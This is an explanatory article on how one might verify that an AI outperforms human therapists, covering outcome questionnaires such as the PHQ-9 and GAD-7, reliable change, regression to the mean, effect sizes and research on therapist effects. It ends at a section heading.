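# Can anyone verify superhuman performance at emotional support and therapy?

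## What therapy is for, and three meanings of "superhuman"

Psychotherapy is the treatment of psychological distress through conversation, usually with a trained person and by a recognisable method. *Recognition of Psychotherapy Effectiveness* (2013), a resolution the American Psychological Association's council passed in August 2012, uses a working definition in which the therapist applies clinical methods and "interpersonal stances" to help people change their behaviour, thoughts, emotions or other characteristics "in directions that the participants deem desirable". The aims it lists include symptom relief, fewer future episodes, personality change, better functioning at work and in relationships, and better quality of life. *Does psychotherapy work?*, a summary from Metapsy, a research group that pools therapy trials, reports that there are a few hundred distinct therapies. The best known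 is probably cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on habits of thought and action. A course often takes 6 to 24 sessions.

Emotional support is older and less structured than therapy. It needs no diagnosis and often has no goal beyond getting someone through the evening. Many people seek it from family and friends, whether or not they are in treatment. Some now comes from large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who already use these models. It describes the attractions as freedom from judgement, availability at any hour, a place to process feelings and a lower price than therapy. It also cites research in which raters sometimes judged a model's replies to be closer to the principles of psychotherapy than therapists' replies.

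Whether that makes the model better at therapy depends on what counts as better. Researchers separate outcome, meaning a change in the client's symptoms, functioning or wellbeing, from process, meaning what happens in the session. The two are connected. The American Psychological Association describes therapy as rooted in the therapeutic alliance, the bond between client and therapist together with their agreement on goals and tasks. But a client can be just as depressed after a warm and skilful session, or improve after a clumsy one. Process is much easier to study, because researchers can work from a transcript and don't have to wait months to see whether the client improves. This is why they use proxies, which are more easily obtained measures that stand in for outcome.

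Amat-Lefort and colleagues mention a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a language model's advice after one 20-minute session, but the advice had no measurable benefit for their wellbeing two to three weeks later. The final variable in their own statistical model is how often people report using AI for support, which is reasonable to study but gives no evidence on whether the support helps.

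### Three senses of "superhuman"

Calling an AI superhuman at therapy could mean three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that its clients do better than those of the average practising therapist. A stronger claim is that it is better than the best therapists anyone can identify. The strongest is that it is better than every human, including therapists nobody has found or trained yet.

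To show that an AI is better than the average therapist, researchers need to compare its clients' outcomes with those of clients seen by a representative sample of therapists. Volunteers, or trainees whom a university can hire cheaply, may be very different from the average therapist, and in a small sample one unusually good or bad therapist can shift the result.

Before testing whether an AI beats the best therapists, researchers have to do something harder, which is to identify those therapists from records of their clients' outcomes and then show that their lead holds up with new clients. Otherwise the group will include some therapists who were partly lucky, and an AI that outperforms it the next year will have beaten a weaker group than "the best" suggests. How far the best therapists stand out depends on the therapist effect, the share of the variation in client outcomes that lies between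 therapists.

No comparison with actual therapists can strictly establish that an AI is better than every human, because the claim covers people who were not in the study. That would take an argument that human therapy has a ceiling, or results so far beyond anything on record that no plausible therapist could match them. Current response rates, meaning the share of clients whose symptoms fall by half, leave room for such results. *Absolute and relative outcomes of psychotherapies* (Cuijpers, 2024) reports rates of 38% for panic disorder, 32% for social anxiety disorder and 24% for borderline personality disorder, and Metapsy gives 42% for depression. If an AI raised the rate for ordinary depressed clients from 42% to 90% in well-run trials, the choice of human baseline would hardly matter, but if it raised the rate only to 48%, the conclusion would depend on that choice.

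Superhuman performance is easy to verify in chess. A beginner who could not have found any of the engine's moves can still recognize checkmate, and ratings are calculated from who beat whom. Some mathematical results are also easier to check than to find. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude Fable, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when polynomial maps can be undone. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short piece of code that checks it, so the checker can be far less capable than whoever found the counterexample. Therapy has no comparable end result to check. The client's life continues outside the sessions, and neither a novice nor a master clinician can tell from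 her case what the sessions did.

### Why one recovery proves little

Suppose a woman with depression talks to a chatbot every night for three months and gets better. She might have got better anyway. *Statistical Issues in TBI Clinical Studies*, a review of brain injury research, cites a meta-analysis of people on waiting lists for depression treatment. Their symptoms fell by 10–15% over 2 to 20 weeks, and about a fifth of them recovered without treatment. *To Mix or Not To Mix?* cites an estimate, from waiting-list and cohort studies, that 53% recover without treatment within a year. During those three months she may also have found a job, started medication, or told a friend what was going on.

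People who seek help can also be expected to improve because of regression to the mean, a statistical effect. If people are selected for an extreme score, their next score will on average be less extreme, even if no one helps them. People tend to seek help when they feel worse than usual, so they will most likely move back towards normal afterwards.

A small example gives a sense of the size. Take a hundred people who fill in a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 54, where higher is worse. Each has a usual level, 20 on average, and drifts above and below it. Each signs up for a programme on reaching 6 points above that level, so the group starts at 26. Suppose that 98% of any deviation carries over from one day to the next, and that random daily ups and downs average out to zero. After *t* days the group's expected distance above its usual level is

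6 × 0.98^*t* points.

That comes to 3.4 points after four weeks and 1.1 after twelve, by which time the average score has dropped from 26 to about 21. Even if the programme were just a blank screen, its owner could truthfully report that most users had improved and that the average gain was five points.

The 98% comes from *Not just spontaneous remission* (Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, 2026), which built a model of this kind and then looked at real patients. The 8,744 patients had referred themselves to an internet psychiatry clinic in Stockholm. They filled in symptom questionnaires on referral and again when treatment started, a median of 51 days later. While they waited, the depressed patients' average score fell from 25.5 to 23.1. Patients with panic disorder, health anxiety and insomnia also improved, but scores on one of two social anxiety questionnaires got very slightly worse.

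The length of the wait mattered surprisingly little. If patients were simply drifting back to their usual level, those who waited longest should have improved most. In the simulation with 98% carry-over, time accounted for nearly four-fifths of the drop, but among the real depressed patients it accounted for less than a fifth. Most of the improvement appeared however short the wait was. The drift described in the example is therefore at best part of the explanation.

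Huhn and colleagues cannot tell from their data what the rest is, but they list some possibilities. Some patients may overstate their symptoms on a form that they think decides whether they get help. The assessment interview may itself be a relief. Measurement error can also produce regression to the mean without any real change in the person. The depression questionnaire has a test–retest reliability of 0.78, which means roughly that people who score 10 points above their group's average the first time will score about 8 points above it the next. The clinic applies no fixed cut-off score for admission, which probably limits this effect. Whatever the causes, a developer who takes the "before" score from the sign-up form will credit the app with a drop that happened before the app gave any help.

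Asking the people involved does not solve the problem. In *Minimal clinically important difference on the Beck Depression Inventory*, which draws on three studies of depressed patients, those who said they felt "the same" had still improved by 4.4 to 6.4 points on the questionnaire. Therapists are also badly placed to judge. *Why Ineffective Psychotherapies Appear to Work* describes 26 causes of spurious effectiveness and warns clinicians against inferring from informal observation that a treatment works, partly because of confirmation bias and the illusion of control. We would need to know how the same woman would have fared over the same three months without the chatbot, which nobody can observe.

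### Trials, control groups and effect size

Researchers make up for the missing comparison by comparing groups. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign people to receive the treatment or to join a control group, which receives something else or nothing. With enough people, both groups have about the same share of those who would recover anyway, those who find new jobs and those who signed up on a bad day. Any difference at the end then comes from the treatment or from chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance could plausibly produce.

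The meta-analysis *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents* found that 39% of young people in therapy had responded about two months after starting, compared with 24% in the control groups. About six young people therefore had to receive therapy for one more to respond. Assuming that therapy held nobody back, about 24 of every 39 who responded in therapy would probably have responded without it. Therapy works, but it probably didn't make the difference for any given one of those 39. In the trials with a low risk of bias, only 28% of treated patients responded, though that estimate is imprecise.

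Services without a control group sometimes compare their results with published figures for untreated people. *Outcomes from a pilot psychological therapies service for UK military veterans* compares a rate of 57% among veterans who completed treatment with published remission rates for untreated depression, which are 23% within three months and 32% within six. The gap is encouraging, but the comparison is between people who finished treatment and untreated people in general, and some of the veterans who were doing badly will have dropped out.

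The results of a trial also depend on what the control group receives. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* summarises an earlier review of depression trials, which found that treatments looked best against waiting lists or usual care, less good against no treatment or a placebo, and weakest against an active alternative. A chatbot that beats a waiting list has done something worthwhile, but that result doesn't show how it compares with a therapist.

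Since trials use different questionnaires, researchers convert their results to a common unit. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual spread of scores between people; when scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. The effect size *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the SD:

*d* = (control average − treated average) / SD, for a scale on which lower is better.

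If treated clients finish at 16 and controls at 20, on a scale with an SD of 8, then *d* is 0.5, and the average treated client is better off than 69% of the controls. Macmillan's *Evaluating Psychotherapies*, a textbook chapter, reports that in the first big meta-analysis, of some 475 studies in 1980, the average client ended up better off than 80% of untreated people. If scores follow a bell curve, that is a *d* of about 0.84. At a *d* of 0.2, the average treated client is better off than only 58% of untreated people, where 50% would mean no effect. A randomly chosen treated person would then be better off than a randomly chosen untreated person 56% of the time, an advantage too small for anyone to notice by watching individual clients.

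Some studies compute *d* from the before-to-after change in a single group, and the result is easily mistaken for the *d* from a controlled trial. Using the spread of 6.3 points among the Stockholm clinic's depressed patients at referral, the blank-screen programme would have a *d* of 0.78. The real patients reached 0.38 for depression and 0.58 for insomnia while still waiting for treatment. A before-and-after *d* from an AI service is therefore not comparable to the *d* from a controlled trial.

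### Care from a person as part of the good

One might object that all of this measures the wrong thing, because part of what therapy gives is being cared for by another person, over and above any good that care does. Similarly, a perfectly worded apology from a stranger is worth little, because an apology's worth depends on who is apologising. A therapist who stays with a client's grief could have turned away, gives up hours of a finite life, and knows something about loss. A client who found out that no person had been there would have lost something, even if her depression score did not change. If that is right, no outcome score could settle whether an AI is the better therapist, because the score leaves out part of what is being compared. Martin (2026), in *"Can AI Replace My Therapist?" Is the Wrong Question*, also shifts the discussion from whether machines can do the job to what counts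 as good psychological help.

This objection concerns value, and the claim about outcomes remains testable. Whether an AI's clients have fewer panic attacks after six months than a therapist's clients is a factual question, whatever one thinks of being treated by an AI. The objection is easily confused with the claim that a human bond makes therapy work better. If that claim is true, the clients of human therapists should improve more, and their scores will already include the advantage.

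The reply is more convincing for symptoms than for wellbeing. Panic attacks can be counted without deciding whether it matters who provided the care. But if having people who care about you is part of living well, then whoever writes the wellbeing questionnaire has already decided part of the dispute. The definition the American Psychological Association uses partly avoids this problem because it lets participants choose the direction of change. An AI could be superhuman for a man who wants to sleep through the night but of little use to a woman who wants somebody to know her.

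Users do seem to differ in roughly this way. In the survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues, older and less well-off users took up AI support for its practical benefits whether or not they trusted it, while British and American users responded more positively than continental Europeans to humanlike qualities. But respondents did not distinguish empathy from humanlikeness, and their answers about the two merged into a single factor. Researchers who ask users whether they felt understood will not learn whether those users would mind that the understanding did not come from a person.

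## How improvement is measured

No blood test or scan shows how depressed or anxious someone is, so most therapy trials rely on questionnaires. Clients report how they have been over the past week or two, and researchers add up the answers. Any claim that an AI gets better outcomes than a therapist will probably be based on these totals.

### The main questionnaires

The PHQ-9 is the depression section of the Patient Health Questionnaire. People report how often nine symptoms have bothered them in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, proposed 5, 10, 15 and 20 as the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression, partly because clinicians would find them easy to remember. To test the questionnaire, mental health professionals who had not seen the scores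 interviewed 580 primary care patients. The 41 with major depression had an average score of 17.1, and the 474 with no depressive disorder had an average of 3.3. A threshold of 10 identified 36 of the 41, but 67 other patients also scored 10 or more, and about half of them had no depressive disorder.

The GAD-7 works the same way for anxiety, with seven items and a maximum of 21. Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006) developed it to find probable cases in general practice, and noted in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* that nobody had yet tested how well it tracks change during treatment. Its scores correlated with a depression questionnaire (0.75) about as strongly as with two other anxiety questionnaires (0.72 and 0.74), so it may partly measure general distress. Still, more than half of the patients with severe anxiety scores did not have severe depression scores.

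Other questionnaires are designed to measure general distress. Lambert (2015) explains that he wanted the OQ-45 to be a single measure of symptoms, relationships, performance at work or at home, and wellbeing. The CORE System Trust, which owns the British CORE-OM, groups the questionnaire's 34 items into wellbeing, problems, functioning and risk. The World Health Organization's wellbeing index, the WHO-5, instead uses five positive statements. People rate each from 0 to 5, and multiplying the sum by four gives a score out of 100.

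| Questionnaire | Sample item | Period | Range | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" | 2 weeks | 0–27 | 10 |
| GAD-7 | "Not being able to stop or control worrying" | 2 weeks | 0–21 | 8 or 10 |
| OQ-45 | "I feel blue" | 1 week | 0–180 | 63 |
| CORE-OM | "I have felt terribly alone and isolated" | 1 week | 0–4 (average per item) | 1 |
| WHO-5 (higher is better) | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | 2 weeks | 0–100 | 50 or less |

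The OQ-45 threshold comes from Pabau, which sells software to clinics. *Psychometric properties of Clinical Outcomes in Routine Evaluation-Outcome Measure (CORE-OM)*, a study in Colombia and Peru, supports the CORE-OM threshold.

Besides test–retest reliability, researchers usually report internal consistency, which measures how closely the answers to different items go together. A perfect score on either is 1. The PHQ-9 has an internal consistency of 0.86 to 0.89 and a retest reliability of 0.84, and the GAD-7 has 0.92 and 0.83. *Estimating Variability in Outcomes Attributable to Therapists* (Wampold and Brown, 2005) reports an internal consistency of 0.94 for a 30-item version of the OQ-45 and a retest reliability of 0.80 over three weeks. *The factor structure and psychometric properties* reports that, among 81 Norwegian students, the retest correlation was 0.76 for the CORE-OM as a whole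 but only 0.35 for its risk items. The risk items cover rare and serious things such as self-harm, and when nearly everyone scores zero, one or two changed answers can change the correlation substantially.

### Telling change from error

Suppose a client's PHQ-9 score drops from 17 to 12. She may be less depressed, or she may have filled in the first form on a bad morning. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed what is now the standard way to tell these apart, the reliable change index:

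(*x*₂ − *x*₁) / (SD × √2 × √(1 − *r*))

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the scores before and after treatment, SD is the spread of people's scores before treatment, and *r* is the test–retest reliability. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the change is probably not just measurement error.

*Reliable change and the reliable change index* (Blampied, 2022) derives the threshold for reliable change by treating each score as the person's true score plus a random error. The typical size of that error is SD × √(1 − *r*), where SD is the spread of scores between people and *r* is the questionnaire's reliability. For the PHQ-9, with an SD of 6 and a reliability of 0.84, it is 6 × √0.16, or 2.4 points. A change score contains two such errors, one from each form. If they are independent, their variances add, so the typical error in the difference is √2 times as large, or about 3.4 points. These errors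 follow a bell curve, which has 95% of its values within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so 95% of people who have not changed will show a difference of less than 1.96 × 3.4, or about 6.7 points. The client's drop of 5 points doesn't count as reliable, because she would have needed a drop of at least 7.

The threshold depends a good deal on which reliability figure goes into the formula. Some researchers might use the internal consistency of 0.89, which lowers the threshold to 5.5 points. *The reliability and validity of PHQ-9 in patients with major depressive disorder* retested 54 hospital patients after two weeks and found a reliability of 0.74, which raises it to 8.5. That is probably too strict, because some of those patients will really have improved or worsened in two weeks, and the formula treats their change as error. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies manual* (2018), the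 handbook for England's public therapy service, sets the threshold at 6 points for the PHQ-9 and 4 for the GAD-7. OQ Measures, which publishes the OQ-45, sets that questionnaire's threshold at 14. If two services use different thresholds, nobody can compare the shares of clients they report as improved.

Even with the right threshold, about 2.5% of people who haven't changed will count as improved, and another 2.5% as worse. An app that helped none of its 100,000 users could therefore report about 2,500 reliable improvements from measurement error alone. It could also count people who would have recovered anyway, because the index doesn't identify why a score changed.

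Jacobson and Truax's second test is whether the client ends up in the normal range. They proposed three possible cutoffs: two SDs below the average of people with the disorder, two SDs above the average of people without it, or the point between the two averages that is the same number of SDs from each. The averages that Kroenke and colleagues found, with SDs of 6.1 and 3.8, give cutoffs of 4.9, 10.9 and 8.6 on the PHQ-9. NHS England counts scores of 10 or more as clinical cases. A client who goes from 24 to 16 has improved reliably but not recovered. One who goes from 11 to 8 has dropped below the NHS cutoff, but the change could easily be measurement error.

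Many clients feel better after much smaller changes. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) used data from 1,122 patients in two depression trials to find the change at which a patient had a 50% chance of saying that they felt better. That change averaged 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7, but it ranged from zero for the mildest cases to as much as 14 points on the PHQ-9 for the most severe. Even with the threshold adjusted to each patient's starting score, the questionnaire result differed from what the patient reported in 28% of cases.

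### Why groups are easier to compare than people

A scale can be precise enough to compare an AI with a therapist even if one client's score has to move by 7 points to show reliable change. Trials compare averages, and random errors largely cancel out when researchers average over many people. With an SD of 6 and 200 clients in each group, a trial can estimate the difference between the groups to within about 1.2 points either way. Unreliability shrinks effect sizes, since the observed *d* is the true *d* multiplied by √*r*, where *r* is the scale's reliability. But with a reliability of 0.84, a true *d* of 0.50 drops only to 0.46, and the trial needs only about 19% more participants than it would with a perfectly reliable scale.

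A difference too small to count as reliable change in one client can still be worth testing for in a trial. In a Stockholm trial, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*) decided in advance to accept AI feedback that was at most 0.30 SD worse than human feedback. That was 3.32 points on their social anxiety questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 68. NHS England requires a change of 10 points on the same questionnaire before it counts one person's change as reliable.

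This is a good argument for using the scales, but it applies only to random error. If everyone in one group skews their answers in the same direction, a larger trial will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

### Clients' ratings and clinicians' ratings

Clients are the most likely source of such a bias because they know whether they have had therapy, whereas a placebo pill can keep patients in a drug trial from knowing whether they got the drug. *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression* (Miguel, Harrer and colleagues, 2025) separates two effects of knowing. Hope may actually improve a client's mood, and disappointment at being assigned to the control group may worsen it. In that case the scores are accurate, even if therapy technique had little to do with them. Or clients may feel the same as before and only rate themselves differently.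 The same problem comes up when clients know whether their provider is a person or an AI.

Miguel and colleagues pooled 91 trials, with 7,250 participants, in which both clients and clinicians rated the benefits of therapy. The clients' ratings showed a smaller effect, 0.75 compared with 0.87 in the clinicians' ratings. If clients flattered their therapy, we would expect their ratings to show a larger effect than those of clinicians who didn't know which clients had had it. But those clinicians' ratings were also higher than the clients', by 0.10. The gap was 0.20 when the clinicians did know or the trial report didn't make it clear, though that estimate rests on only 17 trials. There was no gap in trials with general adult samples.

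These results count against the simple version of the worry, in which grateful clients inflate their scores. They don't settle it, because a clinician rating depression relies mostly on what the client says in the interview. A client who wants the therapy to have worked may give the clinician the same overly positive account they gave on the form. The trials also compared therapy with control conditions, so we can't be sure the two kinds of rating would agree as well about a small difference between two good treatments.

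Clients and clinicians agree much less about individual cases. According to *Clinical research challenges posed by difficult-to-treat depression*, their ratings at the start of a trial often share only about 25% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.5. Miguel and colleagues cite a study of depressed inpatients in which patients and clinicians did not agree at all about who had got worse. A developer could therefore collect both ratings and publish whichever looked better, unless the trial had named its main measure in advance.

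### The same answer with a different meaning

Therapy can also change how clients understand the questions. A man who has worried all his life and hardly notices it might tick "several days" for trouble controlling worry when he starts therapy. His therapist teaches him to notice when he is worrying, and three months later he ticks "nearly every day", although he worries less than before. If another client learns to compare herself with people who are worse off, her score might improve even though her life hasn't changed. Researchers call this response shift. Whether the second client has improved is partly a philosophical question, since therapy is sometimes meant to help people see their lives in a better light.

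One sign of response shift would be a mismatch between the change in a client's scores and the change they say they feel. In one of Bauer-Staeb and colleagues' trials, patients who said at the first follow-up that they felt the same as before had improved by 2.2 points on the PHQ-9. But those patients may have misremembered how bad they had felt, and some of the improvement could be regression to the mean.

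Response shift would barely distort a comparison between an AI and a therapist if it affected both groups of clients equally. But it may not, especially if one provider spends more time encouraging clients to describe their lives in positive terms. Those clients could score better on every questionnaire in the table without sleeping better or seeing more of their friends.

### What the totals leave out

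Two depression questionnaires may measure rather different things. Miguel and colleagues cite a 2017 comparison in which the psychologist Eiko Fried counted 52 symptoms across seven common depression scales and found little overlap in the scales' content. A nine-item questionnaire omits most of those symptoms. If an AI were better than therapists at improving sleep but worse at reducing guilt, which of them scored better overall could depend on how many items the scale gave to each symptom. Jacobson and Truax found a similar problem in marital therapy, where some couples had recovered according to one marital satisfaction questionnaire but not another.

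The GAD-7 also has large gaps when researchers use it to measure anxiety in general. NHS England points out that it has no items on panic attacks, obsessions, intrusive memories or fear of social situations, and recommends a more specific questionnaire for each. NHS England's manual also describes how a falling score can mislead. A client with post-traumatic stress may have fewer intrusive memories because he is recovering, or because he has got better at avoiding reminders of what happened. Similarly, a socially anxious woman who starts spending her evenings with a chatbot might feel calmer and score lower on the GAD-7 because she no longer goes anywhere that frightens her. A social anxiety questionnaire with items on avoidance would be more likely to detect this.

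Symptoms are also a weak guide to the rest of a client's life. Kroenke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the PHQ-9 and a measure of social functioning, so the two share about 27% of their variance. The correlation with the number of days on which patients could not carry on as usual was 0.39, or about 15% of variance. NHS England therefore also has clients report how much their problems interfere with work, home, leisure, social life and family, and warns that functioning does not always improve when symptoms do. The OQ-45 and the CORE-OM include questions about some of these areas, but a client's total score can improve a lot while her relationships do not improve.

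Autonomy is even harder to detect from the scores. Two women might both go from 18 to 5 on the PHQ-9, though one has learned to handle her low moods and hasn't spoken to her provider for a month, while the other feels fine only as long as she can talk to it every night. The difference would show only if the provider disappeared. Since the PHQ-9 covers just two weeks, researchers would have to keep sending it out for months or years after treatment to find out who stays well, and routine services seldom do this. NHS England collects scores at every session, which gives it outcome data on 98.5% of the clients who have a course of treatment, but it judges the outcome by the last available score, so a client who relapses a few months later still counts as recovered.

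Outcome questionnaires may not ask about what a client wants from therapy. Jacobson and Truax argued that standards for success should come from what clients, clinicians and researchers expect of therapy, rather than from statistics. They listed standards that others had suggested, including the disappearance of the original problem and a change that friends and relatives would recognise. Some therapists have clients write down their own problems or goals and rate them each week, which gets closer to what the client came for. But one client's "sleep through the night" and another's "forgive my father" have no common unit, and a provider could score well simply by steering clients towards easy goals. Satisfaction scales do not solve this, because a client can be very pleased with a provider who has not helped.

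### Is there room at the top?

Two providers can look equally good on a scale that stops at zero, even if one is much better. Researchers call this a floor effect when lower scores are better, as on the PHQ-9. How much it matters depends on the clients.

For people with moderate or severe depression, the PHQ-9 leaves plenty of room to show better results than excellent therapists get. Suppose excellent therapists bring such clients to an average score of 9. A provider that brought similar clients to 3.3, the average Kroenke and colleagues found for people with no depressive disorder, would beat the therapists by 5.7 points. If the SD is 6, that is a *d* of 0.95, larger than the effect of therapy over control conditions in the trials that Miguel and colleagues pooled.

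The scales are far worse at measuring improvement in people with mild problems, who may well be a large share of those who use a chatbot for emotional support. Someone who starts at 6 on the PHQ-9 can't improve by the 7 points needed for a reliable change, whoever treats her. Among the patients with no depressive disorder, 73% already scored between 0 and 4. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues also suspect that the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 are not sensitive enough at the low end. If a trial among such users found no difference between an AI and a therapist, that could be because there is none or because the scales can't detect it.

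A score of zero on the PHQ-9 means only that none of nine depressive symptoms has been a problem recently. A person with that score may be flourishing or merely getting by, and a wellbeing scale such as the WHO-5 can partly distinguish the two. A score of 100 on the WHO-5 requires feeling cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life all of the time, which must be rare even among people who don't need therapy. But the scale's five items don't measure whether someone has anyone to confide in.

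Researchers looking for a provider far better than today's best should therefore recruit seriously unwell people and count how many reach the normal range, how quickly, and how many are still there after two years. The best human results leave a lot of room for improvement on these measures. None of these five questionnaires measures whether contented people become wiser or closer to their families, so a provider who excelled at that would need different measures.

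## How much therapists differ in their results

If all therapists got about the same results, an AI that beat the average therapist would also beat the best. The larger the therapist effect (how much results differ between therapists), the further above average an AI has to be to beat the best.

### Clients grouped by therapist

Each therapist treats many clients, and most clients see one therapist at a time. Statisticians describe the clients as nested within therapists. Outcomes differ among the clients of any one therapist, and the average outcome also differs from one therapist to the next. The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses the variation between therapists as a share of the total:

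ICC = variance between therapists / (variance between therapists + variance between clients of the same therapist)

Variance is the SD squared. An ICC of 0.05 means that 5% of the variance in outcomes is between therapists. The ICC is also the expected correlation between the outcomes of two clients with the same therapist.

Variance is in squared units, so we take the square root of 0.05, which is about 0.22. The SD between therapists is therefore about 0.22 of the SD between clients. Suppose clients' PHQ-9 scores at the end of therapy have an SD of 6. The clients of a therapist one SD above average, who gets better results than about 84% of her colleagues, would end up scoring 1.3 points lower than they would with an average therapist. For a therapist two SDs above average, ahead of about 98% of colleagues, the difference would be 2.7 points.

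Wampold and Brown's calculation shows why the choice of outcome matters. They analyzed questionnaires from 6,146 clients of 581 therapists in an American health insurer's network. In the clients' final scores, the variance was 24.5 between therapists and 288.6 between clients of the same therapist, an ICC of 0.078. But some therapists had clients who were more distressed to begin with, and such clients tend to finish with worse scores whoever treats them. After Wampold and Brown adjusted for each client's first score, the two variances fell to 8.5 and 149.8, and the ICC to 0.054. The adjustment removed about half of the variance between clients but two-thirds of the variance between therapists, so much of the apparent difference between therapists came from how distressed their clients were at the start.

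Luck also contributes to the differences in therapists' average results. If all therapists were equally good and each had ten clients, their averages would still vary, with an SD of about 0.32 times the SD between clients. That is more than the 0.22 implied by an ICC of 0.05. Researchers therefore estimate how much spread luck alone would produce and count only the remainder as differences between therapists.

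### From "supershrink" to 5%

*A systematic review of therapist effects* (Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019) traces the subject back to Ricks, who in 1974 compared two therapists of emotionally disturbed adolescents. Of the 15 adolescents who saw one therapist, 4 developed schizophrenia as adults (27%), compared with 11 of the 13 who saw the other (85%). The first therapist, whom the adolescents called "supershrink", put in more effort, did more to support their independence and got on better with their parents. The other became depressed and had little energy for the most disturbed cases. A comparison of two therapists cannot show how much therapists in general differ.

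For a long time, most researchers did not check whether therapists differed in their results. Kim, Wampold and Bolt (2006), in *Therapist effects in psychotherapy*, attribute this partly to the fact that agriculture was one of the fields in which the controlled experiment developed. Researchers there compared farming methods and ignored differences between farmers. Crits-Christoph and Mintz (1991), in *Implications of Therapist Effects for the Design and Analysis of Comparative Studies*, reviewed a decade of therapy comparisons in one leading journal and found 114 with enough therapists to test for differences. Of these, 77 ignored differences between therapists completely, and only four handled them properly.

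Crits-Christoph and Mintz also reanalysed ten older trials, with a total of 55 therapists and 652 patients. Averaged over a trial's outcome measures, the therapists' share of the variance ranged from zero to 13.5%, but on single measures it reached 39%. In a separate meta-analysis published the same year, Crits-Christoph and other colleagues found an average share of 8.6% across 27 treatment groups, with a range from zero to nearly 50%.

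According to Johns and colleagues, Baldwin and Imel's 2013 review included 46 studies that treated therapists as a sample of a wider population, with 1,218 therapists and 14,519 patients in total. On average, differences between therapists accounted for 5% of the variation in patients' outcomes, which was lower than earlier estimates. The figure was about 3% in clinical trials and 7% in routine practice. But half of the studies had nine therapists or fewer, and Wampold and Brown's study seems to have supplied nearly half of all the therapists.

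Johns and colleagues then reviewed 20 studies from 2012 to 2016, with a median of 57.5 therapists. The estimates ranged from 0.2% to 29%, and the weighted average was again about 5%. The 29% came from a trial of treatment for pregnant women who used drugs. That trial had ten therapists, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left out one of them.

Across the 20 studies, those with more therapists tended to report smaller effects (a correlation of −0.67). One reason may be that an estimated share can't fall below zero, so large errors in small studies are usually overestimates. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a large effect than a negligible one. The three trials in the review are a poor guide for the same reason. Their average ranged from 8% to 17%, depending on how Johns and colleagues weighted them. The 17 studies of routine practice averaged about 5% whichever weighting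 they used, so 5% is a reasonable figure for ordinary outpatient therapy.

### One trial, two answers

In 2006, two teams published analyses of the same therapists and reached different conclusions. The data came from a depression trial run by the US National Institute of Mental Health that compared cognitive behavioural therapy with interpersonal therapy, which focuses on the client's relationships. Irene Elkin, who had led the trial, and her colleagues found no significant therapist effects. Kim and colleagues concluded that therapists accounted for about 8% of the variance in outcomes.

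One might suspect that one team treated the therapists as a fixed factor and the other as a random factor. The conclusions of a fixed analysis apply only to the therapists who took part, whereas a random analysis uses them as a sample to draw conclusions about others like them. The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose 17 equally good therapists treat 119 clients. In a simple fixed analysis with no correction for chance, we would expect the therapists to appear to explain about 14% of the variance, only because some happened to get clients who did well.

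But both teams treated therapists as random, so this choice does not explain their disagreement. An earlier analysis of the trial, from 1996, treated therapists as fixed, and Kim and colleagues point out another problem with it. The researchers had sorted therapists into more and less effective groups by their clients' outcomes, so the groups were bound to differ.

The two 2006 teams' results differed less than their conclusions suggest. Kim and colleagues' 8% is the average of estimates that ran from 1% to 12%, most of which were not statistically significant either. On the clinician-rated Hamilton depression scale alone, the therapists' share was 1% in one analysis and 12% in another. The 1% analysis included patients who had dropped out. The 12% analysis excluded them and also allowed for the possibility that some therapists do better with severe cases than with mild ones.

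The trial had only 17 therapists, with about seven patients each. By a standard formula, an estimate of 8% from a trial of that size has a typical error of about 7 percentage points, so the true share could have been anything from zero to about 20%. For Wampold and Brown's 581 therapists, the typical error is less than 1 point. Elkin's team reported that they had no good evidence of a difference, and Kim's team reported their best guess at its size, so both can be right about the same data.

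Estimates also depend on whether researchers analyse every session or only the scores before and after treatment, as Lutz, Leon and colleagues pointed out in their 2007 review of the dispute, *Therapist Effects in Outpatient Psychotherapy*. In their data, from 60 therapists and 1,198 clients, more than half of the variance was session-to-session fluctuation in the same client's scores. Therapists accounted for 8% of the total variance including that fluctuation, but 17% of the variance in how fast clients improved. Both figures are correct, but the 8% is not comparable with a before-and-after estimate from another study. Johns and colleagues describe two very similar English services that used the same questionnaires. Researchers who included sessions as a separate level in their analysis put the therapists' share of the variance at about 1%, and researchers who did not put it at 6–7%, though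 the first group had also not allowed for how severe clients' problems were at the start.

The size of the therapist effect also matters when comparing treatments. Crits-Christoph and Mintz simulated trials of three equally good treatments and analysed them as if therapists made no difference. Only 5% of these trials should have shown a significant difference by chance, but 23% did when each therapist had eight patients and therapists accounted for 15% of the variation in outcomes. In the NIMH trial, interpersonal therapy had seemed to work better for severely depressed patients, but when Kim and colleagues accounted for differences between therapists, their estimate of the difference between the treatments fell to zero.

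A trial that compares an AI with a few human therapists has the same weakness. Suppose ten therapists treat 20 clients each, with an ICC of 0.05. The uncertainty in the human average then comes about equally from which therapists and which clients happened to take part. The 200 clients give about as much information about that average as 103 clients who each had a different therapist.

### When the choice of therapist matters more

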